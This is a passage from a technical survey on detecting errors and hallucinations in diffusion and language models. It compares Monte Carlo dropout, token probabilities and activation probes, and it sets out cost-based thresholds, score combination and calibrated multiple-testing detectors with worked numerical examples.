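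Dropout has helped very little on ordinary pictures. De Vita and Belagiannis tested it on two diffusion models by generating 60,000 images and filtering out 10,000. Filtering with dropout instead of at random lowered the FID from 3.289 to 3.268 on small ImageNet pictures, and from 13.494 to 13.435 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are even smaller. They couldn't test dropout on their other models because the developers had trained those models without it.

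The best evidence for dropout comes from medical scans. Doctors often inject a dye to make blood vessels stand out in a CT scan, and a diffusion model can predict what that scan would look like from one taken without dye. Some patients have had both scans, so the prediction can be checked against the real one. In *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) used a model that generates an image of the aorta, the body's largest artery, and marks the channel through which blood flows. They counted a pixel as wrong if this marking differed from the one on the real scan.

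They compared six ways to estimate uncertainty for each pixel. The first five generated 400 images per case. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong pixels within the aorta.

| What varies between the images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropout masks and starting noise | 0.830 |
| Weights supplied by a second network, and starting noise | 0.815 |
| Starting noise only | 0.809 |
| Position, angle and size of the input scan | 0.787 |
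| Four separately trained models, and starting noise | 0.689 |
| Last-layer weights (Laplace approximation, one pass) | 0.493 |

Dropout did best, but it beat restarting the same model with different noise by only 0.021, and restarting works without dropout layers. The dropout images also started from different noise, so much of their disagreement may have come from the noise rather than the dropout masks.

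Pixel variance works far better here than on ordinary pictures, probably because the patient's scan determines where everything should be. The researchers also measured the AUROC only inside the aorta, so a cluttered background couldn't affect the result.

Whole images were scored by averaging the uncertainty over their pixels or taking its highest values. Monte Carlo dropout detected the worst failures with an AUROC above 0.9, but its performance fell as the definition of failure widened to include smaller faults. It is therefore better at rejecting badly wrong images than at ranking good ones. On scans of 61 patients from hospitals in five countries, none of them used in training, its AUROC was still above 0.8 in most settings.

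### Reading a diffusion model's activations

Some detectors avoid repeated generation by reading signals inside the network while it makes a single image. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts whether requested objects will be missing from the image, such as the cat in a picture of "a cat and a clock". The method combines a forecast of the finished picture with the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. If an object is likely to be missing, the system restarts with different noise.

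*Diffusion Probe* (2026) trains a small image-processing network on early internal signals to predict the quality of the final picture. Its predictions are nearly useless at the first step and best at around step 10, where their rank correlation with the final quality score was 0.79 for the image generator FLUX. Like a probe applied at the end of a question, such a detector can save computation by flagging a bad output before it is complete.

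Early checks take more computation for video than for images. Many detectors convert the model's compressed internal version of the picture into a visible preview, and *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that doing this for a whole clip at every step would take too much computation to be practical.

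## Thresholds, costs and combined detectors

The people who run a system have to use the detector's score to decide whether to show an output, withhold it or pay someone to check it. They can't work out from AUROC how many of the flagged outputs will be wrong, because that depends on the threshold and on how common errors are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. At the chosen threshold, a detector catches 80% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 160 wrong outputs and 980 correct ones, so only 14% of the 1,140 flagged outputs are wrong. If 30% of the model's outputs are wrong, the same detector flags 2,400 wrong outputs and 700 correct ones, so 77% of the flagged outputs are wrong.

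A flag multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, that factor is 8. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a flag raises the odds from 2:98 to 16:98. If 30% are wrong, it raises them from 30:70 to 240:70.

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but few deployed systems are wrong half the time. A detector that looks precise in such a test may raise mostly false alarms in use. Its probabilities also need to be corrected for the system's actual error rate. For example, if a detector trained on data that was half errors gives an output a 50% chance of being wrong, the corrected chance is 2% in a system where 2% of outputs are wrong.

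### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose it costs £2 to have a person check an output, and an error that nobody catches costs £100. A false alarm then wastes £2, and missing an error costs £98 more than catching it. If p is the probability that an output is wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, flagging the output is worthwhile when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

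Here the threshold is 2/100, so any output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong is worth checking. If an uncaught error costs only £10, M falls to £8 and the threshold rises to 20%.

These costs also determine whether a detector is worth using. In the example with 2% errors, the detector misses 40 errors and raises 980 false alarms. If an uncaught error costs £100, these mistakes cost £5,880, compared with £19,600 for checking nothing. If it costs £10, they cost £2,280, compared with £1,600 for checking nothing, so the detector does more harm than good unless it uses a stricter threshold.

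This rule needs calibrated probabilities, which most detectors don't provide. The alternative is to run the detector on labelled outputs, add up the costs at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. But if errors are rare, the cost estimates are imprecise. A random sample of 500 outputs with a 2% error rate contains about ten errors, and a catch rate of 80% measured on ten errors has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

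The detector with the higher AUROC may not be better at the chosen threshold. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions, not whether its answers are wrong. A probe had an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.73 for an entropy score, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable with 135 groups of questions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive groups and entropy missed 64%.

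### What each signal requires

The table compares the three signals for a model that is already in use.

| | Token probabilities | Monte Carlo dropout | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An interface that returns probabilities, or the weights | The weights, ideally of a model trained with dropout | The weights and hidden states |
| Labelled data | None for ranking, some for setting a threshold | None for ranking, some for setting a threshold | Usually hundreds or thousands of labelled answers |
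| Extra forward passes | None | Often 10 to 30 for a finished text; many more to generate new texts | None if the model reads its own answer |
| Delay | Almost none | Rescoring has to wait for the finished text; new generations take longer | Almost none, and some probes work before the answer |
| When the model changes | Check the threshold and the ranking again | Check both again; the method may fail if the new model has no dropout | Retrain the probe on the new hidden states |

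Retraining a probe doesn't always require new labels, because texts labelled for one model can be reused for another, as Obeso and colleagues found.

Ou and colleagues rate the computation for token scores as low, and for both dropout and semantic entropy probes as high. Their "high" category covers training as well as use. A trained probe takes almost no computation to apply, whereas dropout needs extra passes for every output.

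Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, timed these methods on a translation system. Producing the translations and their token scores took 834 seconds. A dropout score that compares newly generated translations took 4,110 seconds, nearly five times as long, and all but 57 of those seconds were spent running the model. An ensemble took 9,533 seconds. Extracting hidden states and measuring their distance from those of the training data took 152 seconds, probably because this doesn't require generating a translation token by token. On question answering, the token score took 2,087 seconds and the dropout score 7,888, though the latter varied widely between runs.

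Access to the model is often the tightest constraint. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) reports that interfaces to closed models typically return log-probabilities for only a few top candidates per token. That is enough to calculate the sequence log-probability if the chosen token is always among them, but not the exact entropy. For example, if the five visible candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the other 0.08 could belong to four more tokens or to the whole remaining vocabulary, so the entropy could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.1 bits. Moslonka and Garnier's detector avoids this problem by learning from labelled answers how much weight to give each visible candidate's contribution to the entropy.

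Providers can change what an interface returns when they release a new model, which may break a detector built on token probabilities. If the interface returns no token probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using a separate open-weight model to calculate the entropy of the closed model's answer. This entropy reflects the open-weight model's uncertainty rather than the closed model's, but it may still be useful, since probes on one model can often detect errors in another model's answers.

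### Training a second classifier on several scores

The most common way to combine detectors is to train another classifier, such as a logistic regression, on their scores for labelled answers. *BEACON* (2026) does this with 31 features that require only a model's text, including semantic entropy, agreement between chains of reasoning, and whether the answer changes when someone rephrases the question. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with about 0.58 for semantic entropy alone. A version with four features and five calls to the model reached 0.78, so most of the 31 features added little.

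The gain of 0.23 looks large partly because semantic entropy did unusually badly in this test. The mix of questions may also have raised the combined score. The paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 for TruthfulQA, 0.71 for PopQA, 0.56 for SQuAD 2.0 and 0.54 for BoolQ, all below the overall figure. If the model makes more errors on some datasets than on others, a classifier can raise its overall AUROC just by recognising which dataset a question comes from.

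Adding inputs can also make a detector worse. Chundru and Biswas trained a logistic regression on four inputs from their hallucination checker: the probability from an ordinary pass, the mean and spread over 20 dropout passes, and a measure of similarity to retrieved text. Its accuracy was 93.1%, about the same as for the dropout mean alone, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.960 compared with 0.978. Averaging the ordinary-pass probability and the dropout mean ranked the responses best.

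In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding hidden states to a combination of other signals raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772 (95% interval for the gain: −0.001 to 0.137). But entropy alone scored 0.727, higher than the combination without hidden states, and the gain over entropy would be 0.045. The size of the gain depends on how good the baseline is, as with the conditional gain of Li, Ma and Wang.

### Why similar signals add little

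Two detectors help each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80, and that its scores follow a normal distribution for right answers and another, equally wide but shifted upwards, for wrong ones. Averaging the two detectors' scores cancels out some of their random variation. If r is the correlation between them among answers of the same kind (right or wrong), averaging increases the separation between right and wrong answers by a factor of

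√( 2 / (1 + r) )

The AUROC of the average is 0.88 with no correlation, 0.83 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.81 with a correlation of 0.9. This fits the earlier result for Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe that correlated closely with the output probability added almost nothing to it.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines a probe that predicts semantic entropy with one that predicts correctness. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, using both probes instead of the better one changed performance by between −0.023 and +0.024, with an average gain of 0.004. Both probes use activations from the same model, so they probably share much of their information.

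For summarisation, *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing one score from each group of similar ones. In its experiments, for example, two scores based on sequence probabilities usually did well or badly by the same measures of summary quality, as did two based on distances between hidden states. This suggests that the scores within each pair are redundant, but two detectors can perform equally well overall and still flag different summaries.

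Combining two scores works better when they respond to different problems. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a collection of uncertainty methods, includes one that combines token probabilities with the distance of a hidden state from the training data. The probabilities respond to ambiguous inputs and the distance to unusual ones. The method combines ranks instead of raw values because log-probabilities and distances have different units.

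### Combining scores by multiple testing

Another option is to flag an output if any of several scores looks suspicious, but false alarms then accumulate. Four independent scores that each flag 10% of correct answers would together flag about 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴).

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, control this with a method from statistics. They start with a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, they proceed as follows:

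1. Calculate each of the K scores, with higher values meaning more suspect.
2. For each score, count how many of the n calibration prompts score at least as high, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The result is a p-value, which is small if few correctly answered prompts look this suspect.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Flag the prompt if, for any j from 1 to K, the j-th smallest p-value is at most

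(j / K) · α / [ (1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) ]

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 0, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.030, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.200. The smallest is above its limit of 0.012, so no single score is extreme enough to flag the prompt. The method still flags it because the third p-value is below its limit of 0.036, which means that three moderately suspicious scores are enough together.

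The theorem guarantees, with a chosen high probability over the draw of the calibration set, that at most a share α of correctly answered prompts will trigger an alarm. This holds even if the scores are correlated, but it requires a large enough calibration set, correct labels, and new prompts that resemble the calibration prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover how many errors the method will catch. In the example with 1,000 calibration prompts, the strictest limit depends on only about the 12 most suspect prompts, so a small calibration set is unreliable.

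Li and colleagues tested the method with four scores that measure disagreement among 20 sampled answers. They used two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA, the second of which contains conversational questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage of hallucination-prone prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Dataset and model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
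| CoQA, Llama 2 13B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 40.0 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 54.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 84.8 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 45.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

The combination beat the best single score in only three of eight cases, by at most 1.4 percentage points. It mainly protects against choosing a bad score. Word overlap between answers was the best score for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA, and someone without labelled errors couldn't have known this in advance.

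These results don't test the guarantee, because the researchers adjusted the limits until the false-alarm rate was 10%. They acknowledge that 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. Each dataset had only 2,500 to 3,700 suitable prompts. Merging the datasets to get 3,000 calibration prompts improved most results slightly, but Mistral's catch rate on TriviaQA fell from 81.7% to 78.1%.

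The labels also favour scores based on disagreement. A prompt counted as safe only if at least 18 of the same 20 sampled answers overlapped enough with the reference, so a question the model answered correctly 17 times out of 20 counted as prone to hallucination. Because all four scores measure disagreement, combining them can't detect an error the model repeats every time. The procedure could also use probe or dropout scores, which might catch some of those errors, but the experiments include neither.

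### Checking in stages

Running a compute-heavy check on every output is wasteful if a score that needs little compute can rule out most of them. In the first example of this section, the detector flagged 1,140 of 10,000 outputs. Suppose a second check samples ten new answers for each flagged output, catches 80% of the errors among them and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 226 flagged outputs, of which 128 (57%) are errors. The second check takes 11,400 extra generations, compared with 100,000 for sampling ten answers to every question.

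The drawback is that both stages miss errors, 40 at the first and another 32 at the second. A more lenient first threshold, which catches 95% of errors and flags 30% of correct outputs, would raise the final number of errors caught to 152, but it would also raise the number of final flags to 446 and the extra generations to 31,300. The consequences of misses and false alarms should therefore determine both thresholds together.

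These figures assume that the second check works as well on the flagged outputs as on all outputs. If both checks rely on similar signals, the second is more likely to flag the correct outputs that the first flagged by mistake. Confident errors are a worse problem, because a first stage based on token probabilities never passes them on to the second. A probe or a second model could catch these errors. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs also helps, but with 40 errors among 8,860 unflagged outputs, a sample of 500 would contain only about two.

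Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a score that would suit the first stage. It combines the mean and maximum token entropies in a single answer, so one very uncertain token can affect the score even in a long text. Because an entropy of 0.4 bits might be ordinary for one model and exceptionally high for another, the method uses a reference distribution to put the values on a common scale. They report that the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers, but this doesn't prove they are equally good, since a small test can miss a real difference. They call the score suitable for real-time, large-scale deployment based on its low computing requirements, not on actual use.

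### Testing all three signals on one model

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested token probabilities, dropout and activations on the same translation, summarisation and question-answering models. This is close to a direct comparison of the three signals, but the detectors had to recognise unusual inputs rather than wrong outputs.

Their token score is the length-corrected probability of the most confident candidate output. The dropout score, BLEUVar, generates several texts with different dropout masks and adds up (1 − BLEU)² over all pairs, so it grows as the texts differ more. For activations, they average the hidden states of the input into one vector h and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

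(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training inputs' vectors, and Σ describes how those vectors vary. A deviation counts more in directions where the training vectors vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 16 in the second. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

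The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

| Model and unusual input | Token probability | Dropout | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translator, shuffled words | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| English–German translator, French text | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| English–German translator, Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| English–Russian translator, French text | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
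| English–Russian translator, Reddit comments | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Film-review summariser, BBC news | 0.23 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| English question answering, Russian questions | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Hidden-state distance did best overall, though not for the English–Russian translator. Token probabilities were misleading on French text because the English–German translator often copied French sentences unchanged and gave the copies a high probability. French inputs therefore received higher confidence scores than English ones, even though their hidden states were clearly different from those of English inputs.

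Detecting these inputs is useful because the models did much worse on them. The English–German translator's BLEU score fell from 31 on ordinary text to 11 on Reddit comments. But *LM-Polygraph* points out that such distances can't identify ambiguous inputs that resemble the training data. An ordinary trivia question may therefore have a normal hidden-state distance even when the model answers it with the wrong date.

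A study by He and colleagues comes closer to testing for wrong outputs. It compared token scores, hidden-state distances and ensembles on a BART model that writes email subject lines. Ensembles measure disagreement between models, much as dropout does. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the outputs, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. When quality was measured by factual consistency with the email, mean token entropy scored 0.43, Mahalanobis distance 0.33 and the entropy of the ensemble's outputs 0.23. When it was measured by ROUGE-L, all three scored slightly below 0, and the probability of the whole sequence did best, at 0.18. That probability isn't corrected for length, so the result may partly come from the length bias described in the first section.

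Other broad comparisons leave out at least one of the signals. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) compares its detector with eleven others, from perplexity to methods that read internal states, but none of them uses dropout. Ou and colleagues list dropout and trained probes in their survey but include neither in their tests of direct answers. The three signals therefore have to be compared through pairwise tests, which set dropout against token probabilities mostly in small translation systems and probes against token probabilities mostly in language models. Token probabilities can't serve as a common baseline for the two groups of tests, because how well they detect errors varies so much with the model and the task.
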